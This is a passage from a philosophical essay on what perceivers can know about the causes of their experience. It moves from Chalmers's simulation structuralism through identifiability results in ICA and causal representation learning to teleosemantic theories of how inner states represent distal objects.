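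The reply covers some sceptical cases only in part. If a simulation models the solar system in detail but little else, many beliefs about distant stars are false. If someone entered a simulation yesterday, her memories of childhood may be correct while her beliefs about what she now sees are false. And if her experiences are coherent only by coincidence, no outer structure makes her beliefs true. Chalmers rules out the last case as a bad explanation of her experience, so he still needs the kind of inference Helmholtz and Russell relied on.

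Our knowledge of other minds is a larger gap. Chalmers admits that a simulation may reproduce other people's behaviour without their experiences. A person in such a simulation could know that there is a body across the table but not that it is a friend with experiences. Helton (2023) argues that structuralism cannot secure knowledge of other minds, even combined with the view that minds consist in functional roles, and so saves far less knowledge than we might have hoped.

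Stoljar, in *Chalmers v Chalmers*, argues that this structuralism is also inconsistent with Chalmers's dualism, the view that consciousness is something over and above the physical. Chalmers replies, in *Spatiotemporal Functionalism v. The Conceivability of Zombies*, that structuralism and dualism, as usually understood, do not even appear to be in tension. His structuralism concerns only physical claims, and it keeps words for experience rather than replacing them with descriptions of roles. But he then relies, as the Russellian monist does, on our understanding of experience as more than a role.

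### Whether space is more than a role

Many people feel that in a simulation there would be no lemon in front of them, whatever the computer was doing. Chalmers takes this intuition seriously and traces it to our idea of space. We seem to grasp directly what it is for something to be square or a metre away, not just what effects these properties have. If ordinary spatial claims require space to be as we seem to grasp it, the first premise of his argument is false.

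Chalmers calls the spatial properties that experience seems to present "Edenic", and compares them to colour. Like Johnston, he thinks we can still call an apple red even if its surface lacks the simple quality we seem to see. Similarly, lengths depend on a frame of reference in relativity, and space may not be basic in some versions of quantum mechanics and string theory, but nobody concludes that there are no people six feet tall. "Six feet" must therefore refer to whatever plays the right role. Chalmers describes this role in terms of motion (things change place continuously), interaction (nearby things tend to affect each other more strongly) and observation (spatial properties normally cause spatial experiences).

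Jonathan Vogel disagrees in *Space, Structuralism, and Skepticism*. He argues that distance obeys necessary truths that need not hold of another relation with the same causal profile. For example, if a is one metre from b, and b is one metre from c, then a cannot be three metres from c. But a computer could store the numbers 1, 1 and 3 for the three pairs. A well-written program would never do so, but nothing about storing numbers together rules it out.

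Chalmers can reply that we would call the stored quantity "distance" only if it consistently behaved like distance. That explains why the numbers obey the rule in a good simulation, but Vogel's point is that they *could* have broken it. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether our concept of distance requires the rule to hold necessarily, or whether we would still call something distance after discovering that the rule held only by law.

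The comparison with modern physics also leaves room for a position between Edenic space and pure roles. Someone could accept that relativity corrected our idea of length and still think that "six feet" refers to a relation in space-time that data in a computer don't have. Learning that we were wrong about some features of a thing doesn't show that anything playing its role would count as that thing. To rule out this position, Chalmers needs his thought experiments in which different properties play the roles of space, and people's intuitions about those cases vary.

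He points out that even if his account of ordinary beliefs is wrong, the sceptic gains little, because beliefs about structure would still be true in a complete simulation. A person there might be wrong to think that the lemon is literally a metre away, but would be right about how it relates to other things, what it will do and what experiences it will cause.

### What knowing a thing's nature could mean

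Much of the dispute comes from three different things that "nature" can mean. Someone who asks about the nature of charge may want to know what charge does, which property does it, or what that property is like apart from everything it does. The views give different answers:

| View | What a property does | Which property does it | What it is like in itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langton's Kant | Knowable through effects on us | Unknowable | Unknowable |
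| Lewis | Knowable in principle | Identifiable only as whatever plays the role | Unknowable |
| Schaffer | Knowable | Knowable if any outer thing is | Knowable by his standard, though perhaps not in Lewis's strict sense |
| Causal-role view | Knowable in principle | Settled by what it does, except where roles are identical | Nothing further to know |
| Russellian monism | Knowable through physics | Knowable only if we can match qualities to roles | Known in our own experience, conjectured elsewhere |
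| Chalmers | Knowable | Identifiable as whatever plays the role for us | Left open |

None of these arguments, except general scepticism about the external world, counts against learning what things do. If a thing's "nature" is what it does, we learn more and more about the nature of a lemon's peel by studying the peel and the light it reflects. If "nature" instead means what the peel's fundamental properties are like apart from all their effects, the swap argument gives a strong reason to think that observation can never reveal it, even if such a nature exists. On the causal-role view, it does not exist. No experiment can decide between that view and Lewis's, because a hidden difference of this kind would by definition leave every measurement unchanged.

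## What a perceiver can work out about its causes from its own data

Even if we set hidden natures aside, a perceiver may fail to learn ordinary facts about its causes, such as which cause affects which sense organ, because several accounts of the causes fit its data equally well. Statisticians study when this happens by describing how hidden causes might produce the data and asking whether unlimited data would rule out every account but one.

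In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) call a model identifiable if different values of its unknown quantities always predict different data. In one of their examples, a computer program imitates a coin by drawing a number from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and printing "heads" if the number is above zero. Someone who sees only heads and tails cannot work out the curve's mean and standard deviation, because a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads about 69% of the time, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4. More tosses give a more precise estimate of the ratio between the mean and the standard deviation, but they cannot determine either number.

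This definition is often too strict, so researchers also call hidden causes identifiable if ideal data would determine them apart from a stated set of harmless changes, such as relabelling.

### Two causes that we can rotate

Suppose a creature has two sensors, and two hidden causes, s₁ and s₂, affect both. The causes vary independently, and each has a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The sensor readings are

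x₁ = 2s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₁ + 2s₂.

The creature doesn't know these equations. If it records readings for long enough, it will find that each sensor has a variance of 5 (2² + 1²) and that their covariance, the average product of their readings, is 4 (2 × 1 + 1 × 2).

Now consider two other quantities,

t₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and t₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2.

They too are independent and Gaussian, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In terms of them, the readings are

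x₁ = (3t₁ − t₂)/√2 and x₂ = (3t₁ + t₂)/√2.

The variances are again (9 + 1)/2 = 5, and the covariance is (9 − 1)/2 = 4. On the first account, each cause mainly affects one sensor. On the second, one cause drives both sensors equally and the other pushes them in opposite directions. The accounts differ about the outside world, but variances and covariances completely determine a zero-mean Gaussian distribution, so both predict the same distribution of data.

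The second pair of causes is the first pair rotated by 45 degrees, and any other angle would work as well. Suppose the readings are x = As, where s is the causes and A is the table of numbers that mixes them. For any rotation U, the causes Us with the mixing AUᵀ give the same readings, because UᵀU changes nothing. There are also too few variances and covariances to determine A. Two sensors give two variances and one covariance, but A contains four unknowns. With ten sensors and ten causes, there are 55 variances and covariances for 100 unknowns.

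Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a similar failure for the direction of causation. If two Gaussian quantities are correlated, a model in which the first causes the second fits exactly as well as one in which the second causes the first.

Gaussian causes are an especially bad case. Suppose instead that s₁ and s₂ are each either +1 or −1, with equal probability. Only t₂ is zero when they are equal, and only t₁ is zero when they differ. The two rotated quantities are still uncorrelated, but they are not independent, so a creature that assumes independent causes can reject them as the causes. Independent component analysis uses differences of this kind to separate mixed signals, and neuroscientists use it to find sources of activity in brain recordings. If the mixing is linear and at most one cause is Gaussian, it recovers the causes except for their order, sign and scale.

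### When the mixing can take any form

Sensory signals are rarely just sums of their causes. If the mixing can be any smooth and invertible function, independence is no longer enough to identify the causes, even when they are not Gaussian. Darmois published a construction in the 1950s that shows why. Given any two quantities, such as people's height and weight, we can replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. Within every group of equal height, these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so they are independent of height. We can therefore describe the data as a mixture of two independent causes, height and this percentile. But we could equally well have started with weight and replaced height with its percentile among people of the same weight, or started with some mixture of the two.

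In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed that if we place no limit on the mixing functions, there are always infinitely many solutions, which differ in more than order or scale. They also showed how to construct whole families of these solutions, and published a fuller account in 1999. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this consequence absurd, since on independence alone any observed variable could count as one of the hidden causes.

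The same problem returned when researchers trained neural networks on unlabelled images. Many hoped to learn "disentangled" representations, in which each internal quantity of a network follows one factor in the scene, such as an object's position or colour. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that learning such a representation from unlabelled data is impossible without further assumptions. For any two or more independent factors with smoothly spread values, infinitely many one-to-one functions mix every factor into every other and leave their joint distribution unchanged. One such function turns each factor into a Gaussian by matching percentiles, rotates the Gaussians as before, and then reverses the first step. A network that is perfectly disentangled relative to the original factors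 is completely entangled relative to the new ones, and the images fit both sets equally well.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 networks, using six methods on seven sets of images whose true factors they knew. The random starting point and the settings of each method seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They found no way to pick out the well-disentangled networks without labels for the true factors. The task may still be possible in practice, because real scenes may have a structure that a method can exploit with suitable assumptions. But those assumptions have to match how the scenes arise, and the images alone do not guarantee that they do.

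### What the order of events adds

A perceiver receives its data in a certain order, which the arguments so far have ignored. In the Gaussian example, suppose s₁ fluctuates quickly and s₂ slowly. The correlation between a cause's value now and its value one second later is 0.1 for s₁ and 0.9 for s₂. The true causes remain independent of each other at every delay. But the covariance between t₁ now and t₂ a second later is

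(0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4.

The creature can therefore reject the rotated pair just by remembering what came before. If both causes fluctuated at the same rate, this difference would be zero and the rotation would again be undetectable.

Researchers have proved similar results for unrestricted smooth mixing. According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, Sprekeler and colleagues gave probably the first proof in 2014, but it required the causes to have different correlations over time, which is often unrealistic. A 2017 proof instead required each cause to depend strongly enough on its own past, in a sufficiently non-Gaussian way.

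Side information can also help. This can be anything the perceiver observes that varies with the distribution of the causes, such as which part of a recording the data come from. The causes must be independent within each part, so each new part adds conditions that false accounts have to satisfy. In the simplest proof, there must be more parts than causes. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) suggests that one sense could provide side information for another, so that sounds help to identify the causes of images. It also proves that a model of this general kind is unidentifiable if the distribution of its hidden causes never varies with anything observed.

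The drawback is that side information often identifies less about each cause. In some of the simplest models, one can recover only the square of each cause, so +2 can't be distinguished from −2.

### Changing one cause

The creature could learn still more if something changed one cause and left the other alone. Write the effects of each cause on the two sensors as a column. In the example, the column for s₁ is a₁ = (2, 1) and the column for s₂ is a₂ = (1, 2). Since the causes are independent, the table of variances and covariances is

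a₁a₁ᵀ + a₂a₂ᵀ,

where aaᵀ, the outer product, is the table of all products of a column's entries with each other. If the variance of s₁ rises from 1 to 4, the table becomes

4a₁a₁ᵀ + a₂a₂ᵀ.

The difference between the two tables is therefore 3a₁a₁ᵀ. In numbers:

| | Before | After | Change | Change divided by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of sensor 1 | 5 | 17 | 12 | 4 |
| Covariance | 4 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
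| Variance of sensor 2 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

The square roots of 4 and 1 are 2 and 1, and the positive covariance means that both entries have the same sign, so the column is (2, 1) or (−2, −1). Subtracting a₁a₁ᵀ from the original table leaves variances of 1 and 4 and a covariance of 2. The column for the other cause is therefore (1, 2) or (−1, −2), so a single change has removed the freedom to rotate.

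The creature can work out a₁ without knowing how much the variance rose. The proportions of the change show that a₁ points in the direction (2, 1), and its length follows from the requirement that the rest of the original table come from a single cause. But the creature must assume that only one cause changed. On the rotated account, the same event would have raised the variances of both t₁ and t₂ from 1 to 2.5 and given them a covariance of −1.5. The readings are consistent with that account too. The creature can prefer the first account only because it assumes that causes are independent and that an outside event can change one without changing the other.

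### What current theorems leave open

In these examples the causes do not affect one another, but outer causes usually do. For instance, clouds change both the light on a lemon and the lemon's temperature. Causal representation learning aims to recover hidden causes and the influences among them, usually from data collected before and after interventions. A perfect intervention on a cause cuts it off from everything that influences it. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reports that Squires and colleagues proved in 2023 that one perfect intervention on each cause is enough if both the mixing and the influences are linear. In the worst case, all of these interventions are necessary.

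If each intervention can affect several causes at once, far fewer interventions may be enough. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, prove that the number of interventions can grow with the logarithm of the number of causes. For every pair of causes, there must be one intervention that holds the first fixed but not the second, and another that does the reverse. Six interventions can meet this condition for 20 causes, because there are 20 ways to choose three of the six, so each cause can be held fixed by a different set of three. The perceiver doesn't need to know which causes an intervention affected, since it can work that out from the data as well. The theorem also requires data collected without interventions, a linear mixing that loses no information, and a change in the scale of the random variation that differs from cause to cause.

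Earlier methods relied on what Lee and colleagues call the "rank-one fingerprint" of an intervention on a single cause. The change in the table above is an example because it is a multiple of a single outer product. Interventions on several causes make this pattern harder to see, so Lee and colleagues compare combinations of interventions instead. They also show how the errors shrink with more data, which most earlier theorems did not cover.

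None of these theorems recovers the causes exactly. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) notes that exact recovery is typically unattainable. With linear mixing, the perceiver can usually learn the causes only up to their order and scale. With nonlinear mixing, the best result is usually

Zⱼ = ψⱼ(Z\*_π(j)),

which *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives as the simplest case. Here Z\* stands for the true causes and Z for the recovered ones, π rearranges their order, and each ψⱼ is an invertible function of a single cause.

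*TRACE* (2026) proves a result of this form for causes that change over time, provided that conditions vary enough between settings. In that result, each function ψⱼ either always rises or always falls, so a perceiver could rank the values of a cause, though possibly in reverse order. It could not tell whether two steps between values were equal, much as the loudness of tones preserves the order of their amplitudes but not equal steps between them.

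Other theorems leave the recovered causes partly mixed. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) covers linear models with at least as many settings as causes, and *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) allows the causes to combine in much more general ways to produce the data. Both recover the pattern of influences among the causes, but a recovered cause may still contain a contribution from some of the causes that act on it. Suppose a heater warms a room, and the room's temperature affects nothing else in the model. "The temperature" and "the temperature plus half the heater's output" both depend on the heater, and changes in how strongly it warms the room won't show which is the real cause. In still weaker results, the perceiver can recover groups of causes but cannot separate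 their members.

Most of these theorems also assume that the mixing is invertible, so that different causes always produce different data. Colour vision violates this assumption, because physically different lights can produce the same cone signals. Satellite images of storms come close to violating it. In *The Perception-Physics Paradox*, Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026) tested whether the internal states of neural networks trained on images preserved the physical state of tropical cyclones. In infrared images, intense cyclones with central pressures of 905 and 915 hectopascals look almost identical, and the networks gave them similar internal states. In other cases, the clouds spread while the pressure stayed the same, yet the predicted pressure changed by more than 30 hectopascals. Yao and colleagues do not claim that such networks could never recover the missing differences.

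### Movement as experiment

Most perceivers can intervene themselves. Helmholtz held that each movement by which we alter the appearance of things "should be thought of as an experiment" that tests whether we have understood their arrangement. He imagined a man with no experience of space, who knows only how to undo a movement he has just made. If the objects around the man are stationary, his sensations change only when he moves, and the earlier ones return when he moves back. He can therefore bring back any of a group of sensations at will, and he infers that the objects causing them were there all along.

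Helmholtz noted that turning our eyes changes what we see but not our moods or memories, and he used this contrast to separate what is in space from what is not. He also pointed out that we learn little about the design on a medal by resting a hand on it, but a lot by tracing it with a pencil tip.

He gave two conditions under which such experiments are most convincing. The physical causes that determine the outcome must not also determine our decision to move, and the decision must not affect the resulting perception by a purely mental route. Modern researchers make almost the same demands of an experiment. If patients who were already recovering were more likely to choose a drug, its apparent benefit could come from whatever made them better. If patients felt better merely because they had decided to take it, the drug would not deserve the credit. (The second condition fails for Helmholtz's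 dreamer in the boat.)

Turning one's head, however, differs from raising the variance of a cause. In the example with two sensors, the cause changed and the mixing stayed the same, whereas looking at a lemon from another angle changes its effect on the eye but not the lemon itself. Such movements are therefore better suited to revealing how things are arranged around the perceiver than how they affect one another. For example, a person has to pick up a lemon and an orange to learn which is heavier.

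*Is There Something Out There?* (Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal, 2003) showed how an organism could learn the dimension of the space around its body by moving. Its algorithm works this out from the relation between motor commands and sensory inputs, without information about what any of the signals mean. *Perception of the structure of the physical world*, a follow-up by Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues, applied a more robust version to a simulated rat head.

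The rat had 40 light-sensitive cells in each eye, two ears and eight whiskers, and nine light sources surrounded it. The researchers scrambled its 90 sensor signals into 300 inputs by adding them together in random proportions. They also gave the algorithm 300 motor outputs, which combined in a similar way to control 16 features of the head: six for its position and orientation, and five for each eye. The algorithm then made three measurements:

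- It sent varying motor commands while the lights stayed still. The inputs could change in 14 independent ways. This is two fewer than 16 because, in each eye, the pupil and the eyelids both affect only the total amount of light.
- It held the motor commands constant while the lights moved. The inputs could change in 27 ways, three for each of the nine lights.
- It combined the two sets. If they had nothing in common, there would be 14 + 27 = 41 independent ways. It found only 35.

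The inputs can therefore change in 41 − 35 = 6 ways that either the rat or its surroundings could cause. If the head moves slightly to the left, for example, the inputs change just as they would if all the lights moved slightly to the right. No head movement has the same effect as moving a single light. A rigid object in three-dimensional space can also move in six ways, because it can shift in three directions and turn about three axes. On a plane it could move in only three ways, and along a line in only one. When the researchers issued the motor commands corresponding to the six shared changes, the rat's head moved as a rigid whole.

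The result doesn't depend on how the sensors encode the world. Philipona and colleagues give the example of a light meter with unknown characteristics in a room with one small lamp. The meter's readings will be equal at all points the same distance from the lamp. Similarly, any scrambling of the rat's inputs that loses no information preserves the six shared changes. The algorithm learns something about the structure of space but nothing about its nature. The space was in fact only equations in a program, which Chalmers would not consider a problem.

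Even the structure is incomplete. Three-dimensional spaces with a constant curvature also allow six kinds of rigid motion, so the number six does not establish that space is flat. To find out, the algorithm would have to compare the results of making two movements in different orders, which would also allow it to tell shifts from turns. The researchers had worked out the mathematics for this, but the simulation did not include it. (Helmholtz had argued that experience has to decide which geometry applies to the world.)

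The algorithm also had help, because it collected one set of data while only the rat moved and another while the rat kept still. A real animal would have to discover for itself when its surroundings were stationary. Helmholtz's inexperienced man can partly do this by checking whether his sensations return when he undoes a movement.

### Whether the brain is shut in behind its senses

All this learning uses only the perceiver's own signals. The rat's algorithm had access to its 300 inputs and 300 outputs, but never to the lights. Philosophers disagree about whether perceivers limited in this way can know anything beyond their own data, and the dispute has centred on predictive processing. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals from a model of their causes, and corrects the model when the predictions fail. *Consciousness is entailed by compositional learning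 of new causal structures* (Aksyuk, 2023) describes perception on this theory as approximate Bayesian inference. Causes at higher levels of the model, which are more abstract and last longer, predict those at lower levels, and the lowest level predicts the signals.

A brain can predict its data accurately and still have the wrong causes. The original and rotated accounts of the two sensors predict the same readings, so using the wrong one would not increase the brain's prediction errors. Aksyuk points out that learning in these models is also limited, because it usually adjusts the connections among a fixed set of causes. Aksyuk suggests that the brain also adds a new cause when several unpredicted features persist together, such as red, loud and on the left, and drops it if it does not recur. If so, the brain assumes that features which surprise it together have a common cause. Coincidences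 would sometimes mislead it, but the theorems show that it needs some assumption of this sort.

Jakob Hohwy draws a more general conclusion from predictive processing. He argues that the brain can test its hypotheses about the world only by how well they predict its sensory signals. If it tries to check a hypothesis another way, such as by reaching for the lemon, the result also arrives as sensory signals. The brain is therefore behind an evidential boundary and has to infer everything beyond it, including its own body.

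Hohwy describes this boundary as a Markov blanket, a concept that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for statistical models. A set of variables B is a blanket between the inner variables I and the outer variables E if

P(I, E | B) = P(I | B) P(E | B).

Once we know the state of the blanket, the outer variables provide no further information about the inner ones. For a brain, the blanket would consist of sensory states, through which the world affects the brain, and active states, through which the brain affects the world.

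Andy Clark, who also defends predictive processing, replies that this picture neglects what action does for a perceiver. A fielder can catch a high ball by running so that its image keeps rising steadily, without reconstructing its path or calculating where it will land. Clark thinks brains often use action in this way to stay in touch with the world, without first building a detailed inner copy of it. He concludes that predictive processing gives us no reason to think of the mind as cut off from its surroundings.

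The fielder example shows that perceivers can succeed with little reconstruction, but Hohwy can accept this. The image of the ball still reaches the brain through the eye, and the fielder would run the same way if someone sent the same signals to the brain by another route. Clark's reply works better against the claim that a perceiver behind a boundary must know little. The two-sensor creature has the same boundary before and after one of its causes changes, but it can identify its causes only after the change. How much a perceiver can learn therefore depends less on whether it has a boundary than on what changes occur beyond it and what the perceiver can assume about them. Hohwy could object that the brain knows only its motor command and has to infer what the resulting movement did. The theorem by Lee and colleagues suggests that this objection need not be decisive, because in the theorem's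 setting the perceiver can work out which causes an intervention affected, although it still has to assume that the interventions meet the theorem's conditions.

Other critics object to treating a Markov blanket as a real boundary. Pearl used blankets to work out which variables in a model we need to predict another. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his followers use them to mark where an organism ends and its environment begins. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues call these "Pearl blankets" and "Friston blankets", and argue that the mathematics of the first doesn't by itself justify the second.

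Suppose light from a lemon affects the retina, the retina affects the optic nerve, and the nerve affects the visual cortex, with no other connections. Once we know the state of the nerve, information about the lemon does not help us predict the cortex any better, so the nerve is a blanket between them. By the same definition, the retina and the light just in front of the eye are also blankets, and adding more steps to the model adds more blankets. To claim that the mind ends at one of them, Hohwy needs a reason that does not come from the probabilities, such as an account of which states count as the brain's evidence.

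## Which link in the causal chain an inner state represents

When someone sees a lemon, the resulting state in the visual cortex depends on every earlier link in the causal chain, yet most people would say it represents the lemon. The distality problem is to explain why it represents this distal cause and not the light, the retinal image or the signals in the optic nerve.

Which link a state represents affects what counts as a mistake. If the state represents a lemon, someone who takes a wax lemon for a real one is mistaken. If it represents a pattern of light that real and wax lemons both send to the eye, it is correct in both cases.

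On the simplest theory of content, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the crude causal theory, a state represents whatever reliably causes it. As Garson points out in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, cows reliably cause a person's mental representation of a cow, but so do cow-shaped images on the retina. The theory gives no reason to think the state represents the cow rather than the image. It also leaves little room for error. If foxes in poor light regularly cause the state that dogs cause, the theory implies that the state represents dogs or foxes, so a person who takes a fox for a dog is not mistaken. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

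Nobody holds the crude theory, but more careful theories also face the distality problem. One proposal counts only what causes the state under normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. This may exclude a fox mistaken for a dog. But even in perfect light, a dog affects the viewer only through a retinal image, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* notes. Likewise, a bark reaches the brain through vibrations of the air and the eardrum.

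Other theories select the cause with the strongest statistical link to the state. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, object that such theories tend to select a proximal cause. Suppose a lemon produces a certain retinal pattern nine times out of ten, the pattern produces a certain brain state nine times out of ten, and nothing else produces that state. The probability of the state is then 0.9 given the pattern, but only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 given the lemon. The pattern is also more probable than the lemon given the state, because the state occurs only when the pattern does, but a wax lemon could produce the same pattern.

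These numbers are invented, but the result is general. If a distal cause D affects a state R only through proximal patterns p, then

P(R | D) = Σ P(R | p) P(p | D).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the values of P(R | p), so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Some proximal pattern therefore always predicts the state at least as well as the distal cause does.

Artiga and Sebastián also argue that statistics are the wrong basis for content. Harmless droneflies look like honeybees, which helps them avoid predators. Suppose a predator enters a certain state in 60% of its encounters with each insect, and 60% of the insects are droneflies. When the state occurs, there is then a 60% chance that the insect is a dronefly. But if the state meant "dronefly", it would be hard to explain why the predator avoids an insect it could safely eat. It would also be odd if killing some bees could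 change what the state represents. Artiga and Sebastián conclude that a theory of content should consider what states do for an animal as well as what they correlate with.

### Several routes to one object

Fred Dretske, who developed one of the best-known informational theories, illustrated the distality problem with ocean bacteria that need water with little oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that align with the Earth's magnetic field and direct them down into the sediment, where oxygen is scarce. A bar magnet held nearby may lead them up to their deaths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Dretske hoped that this would be a clear natural case of misrepresentation. It is one if the magnets' function is to indicate water with little oxygen, but if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have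 worked perfectly. Because the bacteria can find such water only by following the field, Dretske thought that nothing about them settles which description of the function is right.

He therefore considered animals that can detect the same thing in more than one way. In Garson's example, a kangaroo rat can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and both lead to the same inner state. The state represents neither the image on the rat's retina nor the sound, since it also occurs when the rat only hears or only sees the snake, which is the common source of both.

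Having two routes also excludes some causes that are too distant. The sun lies behind the image of the snake but not behind its rattle. (The snake's birth lies behind both, so this method doesn't exclude everything that is too distant.)

However, the rat's state occurs whenever the rat receives either the image or the sound, so perhaps it represents "this image or that sound". Dretske replied that some animals can learn new signs. If the rat learns that a certain smell accompanies snakes, the smell will produce the same state, and the rat may later learn other signs. So no fixed list of stimuli gives the state's content at every time, but "snake" does.

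An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reports Barry Loewer's objection that learning ends at death. When the rat dies, the list of stimuli it has learned to respond to is complete, and the state could represent everything on it. Garson answers that a state's content should match the function of the mechanism that produces it. That mechanism's function is to respond to whatever signs each rat learns, and no mechanism in the species has the function of responding to one rat's list. A critic might reply that these signs are still proximal stimuli, but the rat learned them because they accompanied snakes, so we need to mention snakes to explain why the list grew as it did.

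A problem with the appeal to learning is that it suggests that a perceptual system that works from birth and never learns new signs cannot represent distal causes. Dretske later seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement for content.

### What the state is for

Most of the theories that followed rely on biological function. On the usual account, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured past traits of that type. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals to survive, so pumping is the heart's function. A damaged heart still has this function even if it can no longer pump. Theories of content can use this possibility of failure to explain how a state can be mistaken.

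Ruth Millikan's theory emphasises how an animal uses its inner states, and treats a representation as a message from a producer to a consumer. When a frog catches a fly, the producer is its visual system and the consumer is the mechanism that shoots out its tongue. On Millikan's account, the frog's state represents whatever had to be true of the world in the past for the consumer to succeed in the way that led selection to favour it. The tongue mechanism fed the frog's ancestors when there was food in front of them, so the state represents food at that place rather than light or a retinal image, which would not have nourished them.

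A critic could object that the frog's ancestors did need the light, since their tongues would not have moved without it. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* explains how Millikan can answer this. It describes dragonfly neurons that fire only when a small target moves across the visual field in a certain direction. The dragonfly then darts after the target and catches it about 95% of the time. To find what the firing represents, we take the firing as given and ask what else explains the catch. The presence of the prey does, but the light on the retina does not, because its only contribution was to help make the neurons fire.

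This seems to be an acceptable answer to the distality problem, but it leaves open which property of the object the state represents. The frog's state could represent food, a fly or just a small, dark, moving thing. Artiga calls this "vertical" indeterminacy, in contrast to the "horizontal" indeterminacy between links in the causal chain. Millikan holds that the state represents food, because food is what helps the frog, but this approach can have strange results. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu that enjoy seeing red. Every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise or at red flowers, and so happen to avoid snorf, predators that hunt in the valley. Selection favours the brain state that red causes in them, but only because it keeps them away from snorf. On Millikan's theory, the state therefore represents the absence of snorf, although a kimu would happily join a crowd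 of snorf to see a red flag. Millikan accepts this, and argues that what a state represents need not be what causes it.

Karen Neander instead emphasised what the producer responds to. Selection can favour a visual system for responding to something only if the system can respond to it. A frog's eyes react to size, darkness and movement, but not to nutritional value, so on her theory the frog represents something small, dark and moving. Her theory likewise implies that the kimu represent red.

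Neander's theory needs a further step to exclude the light, because the frog's visual system responds to it too. She argued that the system was selected to respond to light only as a means of responding to the object, so the state represents the object.

Peter Schulte objects that Neander's reasoning can select a cause too far from the perceiver. He imagines insects that turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that hunt red insects because they need potassium. The toads respond to the potassium by responding to the red colour it causes. On this reasoning, their visual state should represent potassium, but Neander wanted such states to represent visible properties. Garson considers this a problem about which property of the insect the toad represents, since the colour and the potassium belong to the same distal object. Even so, Neander needs a way to explain why the state represents the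 colour and not the potassium.

Millikan's and Neander's theories both make content depend on a history of selection. Donald Davidson imagined that a chance collision of particles produces Swampman, an exact physical copy of himself. Swampman would talk just like Davidson, but neither he nor his parts have such a history, so on these theories his brain states represent nothing. Many people find this hard to believe. Some defenders reply that our intuitions about such a case could be wrong, just as people who know no chemistry might wrongly think there could be water without H₂O. Others argue that their theory concerns only how representation works in the actual world.

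In *What does it mean to represent?*, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) object that an animal's evolutionary history lies outside the animal, so it cannot affect how the animal's states work now. They suggest that a state represents a snake if the animal can find out that it was wrong, for example by looking again and discovering a rope. This fits the view that the state represents a distal cause, because a closer look can reveal that there was no snake but gives no reason to think that the earlier image on the retina wasn't snake-shaped. The proposal is less helpful for a frog that keeps snapping at dots on a screen, unless the frog can recognise its mistake.

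### States that stay the same when the stimulus changes

Schulte's own solution to the distality problem relies on perceptual constancy, the ability to perceive a stable property of an object while the proximal stimulus varies. An example is size constancy. If a person of height h stands at distance d, and the viewer's eye is level with the middle of the person's body, the person takes up an angle of

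θ = 2 arctan(h / 2d).

This gives the following angles for an adult and a child:

| | Height | Distance | Angle at the eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.8 m | 5 m | 0.36 radians |
| Adult | 1.8 m | 10 m | 0.18 radians |
| Child | 0.9 m | 5 m | 0.18 radians |

When the adult walks from 5 metres away to 10, the angle halves, but the adult doesn't seem to shrink to the height of a child. Suppose some state in the viewer's brain is the same for the adult at both distances but different for the child. That state tracks height rather than angle, because it stays the same when the adult's angle changes and differs between the child and the distant adult, whose angles are equal. To produce it, the visual system must combine the angle with information about distance.

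In *Perceiving the World Outside*, Schulte (2018) uses constancy to repair Neander's theory. Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* quotes Schulte's example of a toad looking at an object one centimetre high. The object's image takes up 2 degrees when the object is far away and 32 degrees when it is very close, but the same cells in the toad's brain become active. No single type of retinal image normally causes this activity. Schulte concludes that the object itself is the only external cause present in every normal case.

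However, the toad's state, like that of Dretske's rat, follows a disjunction of proximal patterns. The cells become active when the image spans 2 degrees and other signals indicate a distant object, when it spans 32 degrees and other signals indicate a close one, and so on. Schulte therefore adds that a perceptual state represents the most natural of its normal causes, meaning the least disjunctive. If several causes are equally natural, it represents the most immediate one, so the toad that hunts red insects represents the colour and not the potassium.

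Garson considers the naturalness condition ad hoc. He also points out that constancy is just one way for many stimuli to produce the same state, so Schulte's argument supports Dretske's more general theory equally well. The first criticism may be too harsh, because philosophers have other reasons to distinguish natural properties from arbitrary lists, including Newman's objection to the structure-only view.

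A greater difficulty is that the proximal patterns may share a simple property. One example is the horizon ratio, which gives an object's height as a multiple of the observer's eye height. If the observer's eyes are 1.6 metres above flat ground, the ratio for a standing adult 1.8 metres tall is 1.8/1.6, or 1.125, whether the adult is 5 or 10 metres away. A state that followed this ratio would stay the same as the adult walked away, but it would also follow a single property of the light at the eye. Schulte would have to argue that height is the more natural cause, or that the visual system uses several cues to size that share no such property. The second reply is close to Dretske's appeal to several routes.

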